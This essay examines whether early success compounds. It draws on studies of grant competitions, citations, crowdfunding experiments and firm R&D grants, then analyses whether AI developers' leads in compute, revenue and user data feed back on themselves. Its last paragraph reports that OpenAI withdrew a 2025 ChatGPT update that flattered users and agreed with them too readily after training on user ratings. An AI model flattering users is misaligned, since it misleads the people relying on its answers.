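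The journal *eLife* published the paper unrevised, with three anonymous reviews. One reviewer called the evidence that the Matthew effect is widespread "very strong and convincing". That seems too generous, given how small the difference near the line was. The reviewer also wanted more discussion of what the model leaves out, such as new fields emerging and funders moving money towards them. A researcher in a newly fashionable field might win twice for that reason alone.

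Another reviewer asked why the team hadn't followed applicants from one funder to another. Traag and colleagues acknowledge that rejected researchers may be more likely to apply to another funder, in which case the study overestimates the effect. The third reviewer doubted that a few researchers are as far above the rest as the model allows. The same reviewer wanted an explanation for the Austrian Science Fund, where the overall pattern was reversed, with 16 percent of early winners later winning a senior grant, compared with 23 percent of early losers.

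Narrow winners and narrow losers had similar citation rates after the first competition when people who never reapplied are included. This suggests that rejection did not make scientists work harder or better, which might have partly corrected the Matthew effect. Among those who did reapply, narrow losers had published more highly cited work in the meantime than narrow winners. According to *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect'*, a summary from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), this is probably because rejected researchers are more likely to try again when their work is going well.

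Nobody has established why rejected applicants stay away. They may conclude that they aren't good enough, even when they missed narrowly. *How success breeds success* (2022) gives this some support by attributing early winners' advantage in laboratory contests to players revising their beliefs about how strong they were compared with their opponents. Rejected scientists may also have less time to write proposals, or less help from their universities.

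### Citations after a famous appointment

Merton's original claim was about credit, and grants are a poor test of it because they bring money as well as prestige. Azoulay and colleagues separated the two by looking at papers that American biologists and medical researchers had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them as investigators. The position is prestigious and comes with a large research budget, which can improve a scientist's future papers but can't change the old ones. If other researchers start citing the old papers more, the new status is the likely reason.

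For each paper, Azoulay and colleagues looked for a similar one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the appointment. The matched papers had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with a similar number of authors and almost the same number of citations before the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of 7,469 papers, so the results cover only about half of the papers.

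The appointment made little difference overall. Papers that were at least two years old gained almost nothing. Papers from the year just before the appointment gained about 3 citations in the first year and 24 over ten years, while their twins received an average of 68. That increase of about a third is large for an individual paper. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on new topics and for scientists who were less well known beforehand. Readers apparently rely more on the author's reputation when they can't easily judge the work.

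Even this may overstate the effect. A paper less than a year old has had little time to attract citations, so the matching is least reliable for the papers that gained. The committee may also have chosen some scientists because it saw merits in their latest papers that citations didn't yet show. Azoulay and colleagues found that members of the scientific elite, from which the committee comes, weren't responsible for the extra citations, but the committee could still have been right about which papers would do well.

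### Giving people success at random

The cleanest solution is to give some people an advantage by lottery. Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues did this on four websites in 2014. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, describes how they donated to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, rated product reviews as "very helpful" on Epinions, gave awards to Wikipedia editors, and added a dozen signatures to petitions on Change.org. In each case they compared the people they had helped with similar people they hadn't. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a news release from University College London, gives the results:

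| Website | Sample | Measure of later success | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 200 projects | Received another donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | 305 reviews | Rated "very helpful" | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 editors | Received another award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 200 petitions | Received another signature | 52% | 66% |

On Kickstarter, a single donation raised the average number of later donations from 1.11 to 2.49. The recipients were chosen at random, so greater ability can't explain the difference.

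Larger boosts added much less. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32 percent of projects attracted a donation without help, compared with 74 percent of those given one donation by the researchers and 87 percent of those given four. The difference between one and four donations wasn't significant. Some levelling off is unavoidable because a percentage can't go above 100, but the first donation still clearly mattered more than any of the next three. In the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^p, this suggests an exponent below 1, so an early lead would tend to shrink in relative terms.

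The petition result was the weakest of the four, and a larger experiment also found a small effect. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) posted 400 petitions for higher taxes on the rich, each starting with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Counting only people who signed just one of the petitions, the average petition gained 0.47 further signatures with the smallest boost and 0.81 with the largest. The researchers had to add about 150 signatures to attract one more.

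But that experiment did not test the effect of the first few signatures, because every petition began with at least five. The boosts were also too small to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, where many more people would have seen it. The experiment therefore measured only whether people prefer to sign what others have signed. The feedback could be much stronger where popularity also brings visibility, as it does on most websites.

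### What could inclusion measures change?

Early success has a real but moderate effect on scientific careers, and some of that effect comes from capable people who stop competing after a rejection. To encourage them to keep applying, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing. RoRI also recommends this, as well as bridge funding for people who narrowly miss out. Similar measures could help an underrepresented group whose members give up more often after a rejection, even if reviewers treat everyone alike.

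However, more applications don't create more grants. Encouraging good people to apply might make the choice fairer and improve the quality of the research, but some applicants who deserve a grant will still miss out, as do the people Merton described as occupying the "forty-first chair".

Encouragement also won't help people who stop applying because they lack time, equipment or a secure job. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) followed 814 applicants to the United Kingdom's Medical Research Council. As in the Netherlands, winners later had more research income but didn't publish more or receive more citations overall. Among women, though, winners were cited more than unsuccessful applicants. Of the 24 female award holders interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during the award. Women praised the protected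 research time the award gave them.

This comparison is weaker than comparisons near a funding line, because it adjusts only for characteristics the council recorded. It also leaves out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere, which probably exaggerates the difference in later income. The result for women is still a reason to doubt that encouragement alone is enough, since the award also gave them money and time.

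### Why companies may be different

For companies, money seems to matter more than the recognition that comes with it. The European Union's SME Instrument gave small firms research grants averaging €1.6 million. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, used the rankings of 14,904 applications to compare firms on either side of the funding line. A grant more than doubled a firm's chance of raising private equity and led to more patents and faster growth. Some firms that missed out only because the budget had run short received a "Seal of Excellence", which certified the quality of their proposal but came with no money. These firms did no better than other firms without grants.

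The narrow winners in the Dutch study got ahead without any visible increase in output. For the European firms, by contrast, money paid for new technology, which helped attract investors. This is closer to the feedback between compute and revenue that people fear among AI developers, and it is harder to offset by persuading the losers to try again.

Firms can also drop out because they are doing well, as many winners of early grants from the US Department of Energy did. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) found that one of these grants roughly doubled a small firm's chance of getting venture capital. The first grants are usually about $150,000, and winners can then apply for about $1 million more. Nearly 40 percent of them didn't, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, and a disproportionate number of those had already raised venture capital. The larger grant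 had almost no measurable effect on the firms that received it, apart from a small increase in patents.

Diminishing returns of this kind don't necessarily rule out runaway growth in AI, because the small firms that gained most were short of money, while the largest AI developers are already rich. A small boost may also be useless in AI. One donation can persuade other people to support a Kickstarter project, but a developer with a tenth of the chips needed for a leading model can't train one. Funding agencies also limit the size of each grant, whereas a company can buy as many chips as it can pay for and its suppliers can deliver.

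The Dutch test would also be hard to repeat on frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and no committee ranks them and gives computing power to those above a cutoff.

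## Does a lead in computing power bring more computing power?

Without a test like the Dutch one, the best way to judge a lead in compute is to look at each step of the loop between compute and revenue. More compute has to make better models, better models have to bring in more money, and the money has to buy more compute. Losses compound, so if each step passes on nine-tenths of a lead, a company with 10 percent more compute than its rival ends up with an advantage of only about 7 percent.

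### From compute to better models

The most detailed evidence on the first step comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability. They estimated training compute by multiplying the number of adjustable settings in a model by the amount of text it learned from, and then by six. To separate the effect of scale from that of better methods, they fitted this equation:

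log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, corrected for guessing. The period effect captures improvements that reach the whole field over time. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever one company consistently does better than others with the same compute. The remainder is what makes a particular model better or worse than its developer's usual standard. By this estimate, ten times as much compute lifts a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

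Mertens and colleagues then broke down the scores of the best model from the first part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80–90 percent of performance at the frontier. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which alone should have raised the log-odds by 2.9. The actual rise was 2.5 because GPT-4.5 did poorly for its size compared with OpenAI's other models.

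This result mostly explains why the best model of early 2025 beat the best model of 2023. It is weaker evidence about rivals competing at the same time, because their compute differs by far less than 5,000 times. Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 percent among those from major developers. By the same equation, a developer with twice its rival's compute would score about 56 percent where the rival scores 50. The advantage may be smaller for the largest models. Among the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the smaller ones.

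Below the frontier, methods matter much more. The compute major developers needed to score about 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period, or 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Nvidia and Microsoft did best on this measure. Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match them. Within a single company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute about 41 times better than those at the 10th. A company short of chips can therefore reach last year's standard with little compute if it has good methods, but this doesn't put it in the lead.

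Developers of large proprietary models don't publish how much compute they use, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates. When they left those models out, compute was still the largest influence at the frontier. A bigger problem is that they excluded reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a question before answering. With ten such models added, training compute mattered less to progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. AI companies began adding reasoning to their models in late 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the data end just as the way of building leading models was changing.

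### Will extra compute matter less and less?

Neil Thompson, one of the three researchers behind the 809-model study, also helped to write a paper with a more optimistic message for followers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models even if the leaders keep spending exponentially more. They started from an estimate of how a language model's error in predicting text falls as training compute C grows:

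error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot reduce a model's error in predicting text below 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the error above 1.7, so the first increase helps a lot and later ones help less.

Gundlach and colleagues imagined two developers who both start with $1,000. The leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year, while the follower never spends more than $1,000. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. With these values, the gap in error peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. The last column of the table assumes instead that the follower gets the better chips but none of the new algorithms.

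| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in error if both get new algorithms | Gap in error if only the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The follower catches up mainly because it gets the leader's methods without having to develop them itself. Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods and companies' own methods contributed about equally to making small models more efficient, so a typical follower probably falls between the two columns. How quickly the gap shrinks also depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap doesn't peak for about ten years.

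The argument also depends on prediction error being a fair measure of useful ability. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scores on a well-known test rise in an S-shaped curve as error falls, so the gap in scores would also grow and then shrink. They also calculated how much text a perfect judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. By their formula, the judge needs about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the gap is largest and about 30 after ten years. The models become harder to tell apart, but 30 tokens is about a sentence or two, so the difference hasn't disappeared.

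A small difference in accuracy can also matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete it only 13 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found in their own model that the leader's advantage lasted longer when a task needed several correct answers in a row. Small differences can matter in direct contests too, such as games, where a slightly better player may win most of the time. Gundlach and colleagues were also unsure that their argument would hold for models that learn by trial and error or from text generated by other models, because these can go beyond imitating people.

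Their evidence from actual models is mixed. They compared the best MMLU-Pro score with the best among models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and the gap closed quickly. But some cheap models come from the leaders, so this mainly shows that users can get good models cheaply. They also compared models by size, which better reflects what a poor developer can train, and found that the gap was steady or growing. They called the data inconclusive.

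The model is more convincing as a reason to expect good AI to become widely available than as a reason to expect leaders to lose their commercial advantage. That advantage may depend on long, difficult tasks, where small differences matter most.

### From better models to money

Customers have paid more as models have improved. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, extrapolated from recent sales, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that demand grew especially fast for coding and multi-step tasks. Better models are a likely reason for that growth, but the revenue figures alone can't separate their effect from that of better products or wider awareness of AI.

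More compute didn't guarantee more revenue, however. Anthropic reportedly spent only a little over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, yet it overtook OpenAI in revenue. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also replaced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of Epoch AI's index of model ability.

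Revenue can also fall quickly. Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before a planned public share sale. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that the company told investors most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and that long-term contracts cover little of it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan thinks competitors' lower prices may be the reason. Even a company with the best model may therefore have to share part of the gain with its customers through lower prices.

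Anthropic had also raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it when it published its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Outside money helped Anthropic catch up, but it may strengthen Anthropic's lead now that the company has more revenue than OpenAI.

### From money to more chips

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to compare what a developer earns with what it spends on compute. The first-quarter figures below are approximate.

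| 2026 | Revenue | Spending on compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.8 billion | $3 billion | $1.60 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.07 |
| Third quarter | $17 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Between the first and second quarters, revenue grew faster than spending on compute. If compute was the only cause, revenue grew in proportion to compute spending raised to the power of about 1.4, which is the runaway case in the earlier growth equation. Under the same assumption, the exponent was about 0.67 between the second and third quarters, which implies diminishing returns. From the first quarter to the third it was about 1.07, close to the proportional growth that leaves the ratio between leader and follower unchanged.

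Compute wasn't the only cause. Anthropic also bought chips because customers already wanted more than it could serve, so the influence runs both ways. Prices distort the comparison too. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than long-term ones. Its compute therefore probably grew less than its spending. One company's results over nine months can't settle whether this is a runaway loop, but the sharp change from one quarter to the next is a good reason not to extrapolate from the spring of 2026.

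Anthropic is responding to these prices by reserving supply years ahead. In November it reported commitments of about $895 billion, most of them for compute and infrastructure. Around $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year, which is well above its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. These plans only work if revenue keeps growing fast, and customers haven't committed to that growth.

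OpenAI may be reserving even more. A Chinese news article, 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛* ("The arms race before the IPO"), cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030. OpenAI wants 30 gigawatts of capacity by then, whereas Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts by September. This capacity may not all be built. Local opposition, grid connections and shortages of parts can delay data centres, and either side could cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice.

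Long contracts strengthen the loop because only a company with strong prospects can sign them. Chip suppliers even take on some of the risk for such a customer. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic can't pay. A start-up with a clever method but no customers would struggle to get these terms and would have to rent chips on the short-term market. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip on that market had risen by about 30 percent that year, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

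So far, Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI has more. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's growth at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. If those rates continued, OpenAI's proportional lead in spending would shrink by a quarter each year until Anthropic overtook it. Money doesn't yet seem to be the main obstacle to this growth. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, draws that conclusion from Anthropic's expansion, but Anthropic is unusually successful at borrowing, and smaller developers may well face tighter limits.

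### Most of the chips belong to other companies

A loop that makes the best developers richer needn't make them the largest owners of compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably had the use of fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI published more precise figures in September, by which time xAI had become part of SpaceX:

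| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million of the 16 million chips running worldwide, or 22 percent. All five developers together had about 38 percent. The world total is uncertain because it assumes that chips go into use three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running and the five developers had about half. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind also overlap so much that either could have been in the lead.

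Google, by contrast, owned around 5 million H100 equivalents, about a quarter of all those sold. It rents many of them to other companies and uses others for things like recommending videos, so DeepMind probably gets less than half. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but used much of it to choose which posts and adverts people see. The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems for biology, robotics and image generation, among other uses.

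Ownership has become more concentrated. The five largest cloud companies' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to the 71 percent mentioned earlier, according to Epoch AI. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and it now takes most of their operating profits. Much of the money comes from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. Their lead in chips therefore comes largely from being rich before the AI boom and doesn't depend on having good AI models, so their growing share isn't clear evidence of cumulative advantage.

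Renting lets a developer overtake others without first building its own data centres, which weakens the advantage of those that did build them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only large company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used. Yet in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Owning the chips hadn't brought xAI enough customers to make using them itself more worthwhile than renting them out. Anthropic's success with customers brought it a rival's compute, so the feedback loop that critics fear helped a company that had started behind.

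The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own needs first and might learn about its business from its orders. This is one reason why Anthropic is arranging dedicated data centres through other partners, with $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. It will still depend on suppliers, but on more of them. If a few cloud companies refused to rent to developers that compete with them, the lead would pass much more directly to the owners of the chips.

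### A lead that needs constant replacement

A company's share of the world's AI computing power shrinks quickly if it stops buying chips, because the total keeps growing. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a company that held 20 percent of the stock and stopped buying would hold about 6 percent after one year and less than 2 percent after two, even if all its chips still worked. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so the chips it had in 2023 provide at most 6 percent of the later total.

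Newer chips can also be better in ways that H100 equivalents miss. This unit compares chips' peak speed at simple calculations, but running a model also depends on things like how fast a chip can move data. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A fleet of old chips therefore falls behind even faster than the count of H100 equivalents suggests.

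A lead in compute is thus mostly a lead in this year's purchases. This makes it less secure than a lead built on owning railways or land, because one bad year of sales or a missed delivery could end it. That is less encouraging for newcomers than it seems, since entry also becomes more expensive each year. Long contracts matter so much because they reserve future supply, which matters more than the compute a company already has.

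The leaders also can't outgrow everyone else indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling it annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically. If growth in compute slows instead, followers may be able to catch up, but the leaders' large existing share would also lose its value more slowly, because fewer new chips would be added relative to the existing stock.

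A fall in investors' confidence could slow purchases sooner. It would weaken the loop for everyone who relies on outside capital, but perhaps least for those who have already raised it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A newcomer trying to raise its first few billion dollars would have no such reserves. A downturn might therefore reduce the total amount of compute and still leave the leaders with a larger share.

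### Universities and countries

Universities have a different loop, in which papers bring grants and grants pay for computing time. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) examined more than five million scientific papers that involve AI and searched their acknowledgements for mentions of supercomputers. It counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. Adjusted for the authors' institutions and earlier citations, the predicted share of novel papers was 16 percent among those using both AI and a supercomputer, 7–8 percent among those using one of the two, and about 5 percent among those using neither.

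This is a large difference, but Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that better researchers may get access to better machines. The same problem arises with repeat grant winners. The acknowledgements are also an incomplete record, and the search found only 62–70 percent of the papers that had used a supercomputer. With that limitation, only about 1 percent of AI papers in 2024 mentioned one. Most academic AI research seems to use much less powerful equipment, and the computing power of private AI supercomputers has been growing faster than that of public and university ones. Researchers without a large machine can still study or apply AI, but they can't train or test models at the scale where companies now work unless a company or public programme lends them the compute.

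Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Bianchini and colleagues found that countries with more supercomputing capacity also publish more breakthrough papers that combine AI with supercomputers. But they counted total papers rather than papers per researcher, and large, rich countries would have more supercomputers and more papers anyway. The European Union publishes a lot of this research despite having much less AI computing power than the United States, so compute isn't the only thing that matters in science.

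China's shortage is more serious for companies at the frontier. Bianchini and colleagues estimate that China had around 15 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025, a fifth of the American share. Bogaart and colleagues cite the chipmaker Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, as an example of the same imbalance.

American export controls restrict China's access to foreign chips, so this part of the gap comes from a repeated penalty rather than a compounding lead. A Chinese developer could win many more customers and still be unable to buy enough chips. But if Huawei learned to make good chips in much larger numbers, the gap might narrow even while American developers kept reinvesting their revenue.

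## Do leads in data and talent compound too?

Data and skilled people might keep a leader ahead for longer than compute does. A developer short of chips can rent them, even from a rival, but it normally can't rent a rival's customer records, and it can hire a rival's researchers only if they want to come.

Developers use several kinds of data, and leads in them don't all compound. Most of the text in a language model's training comes from the public web, which anyone can copy with a crawler, a program that visits websites and saves their pages. Developers also buy private collections, such as newspaper archives and scanned books. Once a model has customers, its developer can also record what they ask, which answers they accept, and where they give up. Radsch (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Layered Data Layered Power* and argues that market power comes increasingly from shaping who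 gets future data, and less from owning a large collection.

Public text gives the leader no advantage as long as it stays public. Private collections go to whoever can pay for them, so they mostly extend the loop in which compute brings in revenue and revenue buys more compute. But a company with more customers also collects more records of how people use its products, without having to buy them.

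### From users to data and back

People worry about a loop in which users generate data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models this loop with two companies that set prices and compete for customers in every period. It distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user. Google Maps learns across users, because data on each driver's speed improves the traffic forecast for everyone. A smart thermostat learns mainly about its owner, which makes that owner reluctant to switch but doesn't improve the product for anyone else. An AI assistant can learn in both ways if its developer trains on conversations and the assistant remembers each customer.

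In their model, a company that wins customers in one period finds it easier to win them in the next, but the company with more data doesn't always win. Suppose two products are otherwise equal, and the incumbent has learned everything it can from its data, which adds 4 to its product's value in each period. An entrant starts at 0, gains 2 per period, and can eventually reach 6 because it makes better use of data. If each period counts for 10 percent less than the one before, the entrant's data is worth a weighted average of about 4.9 per period, compared with the incumbent's 4, so the entrant can afford to sell below cost at first and take the market. If the entrant could also reach only 4, its average would be about 3.4, and its product would need to be better by about 0.6 in some other way. The incumbent benefits when companies care less about the future. If each period counts for only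 half as much as the one before, even the entrant that could reach 6 averages 1.75 and loses.

So a data lead protects a company best against rivals with similar methods and impatient investors. AI start-ups have often had very patient ones.

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) is more pessimistic. In its model, two companies repeatedly choose how much to spend on improving quality, and the one with more user data can improve more cheaply. From almost any starting difference, the market "tips", meaning that one company ends up with nearly all of it and the other never recovers. Both then invest little, because the leader could match any improvement by the follower at lower cost. The leader can also use its data to enter a related market and tip that one too.

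This result depends on quality having no upper limit. If there were one, the leader would get close to it and the follower could catch up, as with an ordinary learning curve. AI probably has some tasks with a limit and some without. Nobody needs a much better answer to a simple spelling question, but there is no obvious limit to how good a model could be at research. The prediction about investment doesn't fit AI so far. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described fierce competition among the leading developers, who have spent far more since. Either the AI market hasn't tipped, or user data doesn't decide who leads it.

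The two models also lead to different conclusions about forcing a leader to share its data. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that sharing removes the cause of tipping. Hagiu and Wright point out that sharing can leave consumers worse off, because an entrant that expects to receive the data soon has less reason to win customers with low prices now. This happens when the entrant's product is already good enough to compete hard but not good enough to win. Sharing is safer for consumers when the entrant is so far behind that it wasn't offering much of a discount.

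### What extra data has been worth

Whether either model matters in practice depends on how much more data improves a product. Patrick Bajari and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), using Amazon's weekly sales forecasts for each product. They separated the effect of having more products from the effect of having more weeks of sales history for each one. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, but by less and less. Statistical theory predicts that the part of the error that depends on the length of the history is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weeks, so halving it takes four times as many weeks. Adding products mostly made no difference. Amazon's forecasts also improved for reasons unrelated to either quantity, probably better methods.

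The Amazon result suggests that an AI developer with a hundred million conversations about cooking would gain little from another hundred million, and that those conversations may not help it much with tax law. The analogy is loose, because language models transfer far more from one subject to another than sales forecasts do.

Web search is a closer comparison, since people type questions and click on what helps. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) uses Yahoo records to test whether knowing more about each user makes it easier to learn from all of them. A 2019 draft, Schaefer and Sapi's *Data Network Effects*, describes the data as about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010, and counts a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. For search terms that started with a 25 percent success rate and attracted 10,000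 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points when Yahoo had longer histories of the people searching, and by about 4.8 points when it had shorter ones.

Each extra search still helped less than the previous one, but longer histories improved results at every number of searches. A company whose customers use its product for everything might therefore learn faster from the same number of customers. The legal scholar Hovenkamp adds that data from one product can often improve a company's other AI products, which would favour Google and Microsoft over a company with a single chatbot. However, the Yahoo records don't come from an experiment, and the terms that frequent searchers use may differ from other terms. An earlier study by Chiou and Tucker, which Schaefer and Sapi discuss, found no sign that search results got worse when search engines kept personal data for less time.

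*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Cliqz, a small German search engine, ran the same algorithm on the same searches with different amounts of user data. More data clearly improved the results for rare searches and hardly changed them for popular ones. Outside assessors, who didn't know which search engine had produced which results, rated Cliqz about as highly as Google on popular searches but much lower on rare ones, which made up 74 percent of the traffic.

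In AI, a follower can probably match the leader on everyday requests without many users, while the leader keeps an advantage on unusual requests that only a very large customer base brings in. But unlike Cliqz, an AI developer can pay specialists to write difficult examples, or can build training exercises for the model.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured the whole loop, including whether better results attract users. From Microsoft's records, they estimated that each doubling of past searches raises the share of Bing searches that lead to a click by the same number of percentage points. Giving Bing all of Google's data would raise that share from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, an estimate they call speculative because it rests on strong assumptions.

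Their evidence on users comes from a field experiment with 2,354 people, nearly all of whom used Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2 percent switched to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent switched, and a third of those chose to stay with it afterwards without being paid. For some participants, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results to make them worse. This lowered Bing's share by about 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback loop between data and users is therefore weak, because more data improves results only a little and better results attract few users. Allcott and colleagues conclude that sharing Google's data would barely change market shares, whereas removing inattention and wrong beliefs about Bing would raise its share from 11 to 24 percent.

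Klein and colleagues are more favourable to data sharing. The two results are compatible because Bing already has an enormous number of searches and Cliqz had few. With diminishing returns, more data helps a small entrant a lot but an established rival only a little. A data lead may therefore keep out newcomers without helping the largest company extend its advantage over the second largest.

AI customers may also care more about quality than people using a free search engine. A software company that pays for every request has a reason to test several models, and AI developers make it fairly easy to switch. Better quality is therefore more likely to attract users, but customers will also leave a company that falls behind.

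### How much do records of use improve AI models?

The clearest early evidence comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from OpenAI's early customers, and about 40 paid contractors who wrote and ranked answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, so a modest amount of feedback made up for a great deal of compute. But a newcomer could also hire contractors to supply that much feedback, and researchers have since published a million real ChatGPT conversations.

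In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported a more direct use of customer behaviour. Its software suggests the next piece of code, and the company retrained the model according to whether programmers accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher, so the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which improved the tool but not the model's programming ability.

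Feedback from users can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Having more of these ratings than its competitors wouldn't have solved the problem.

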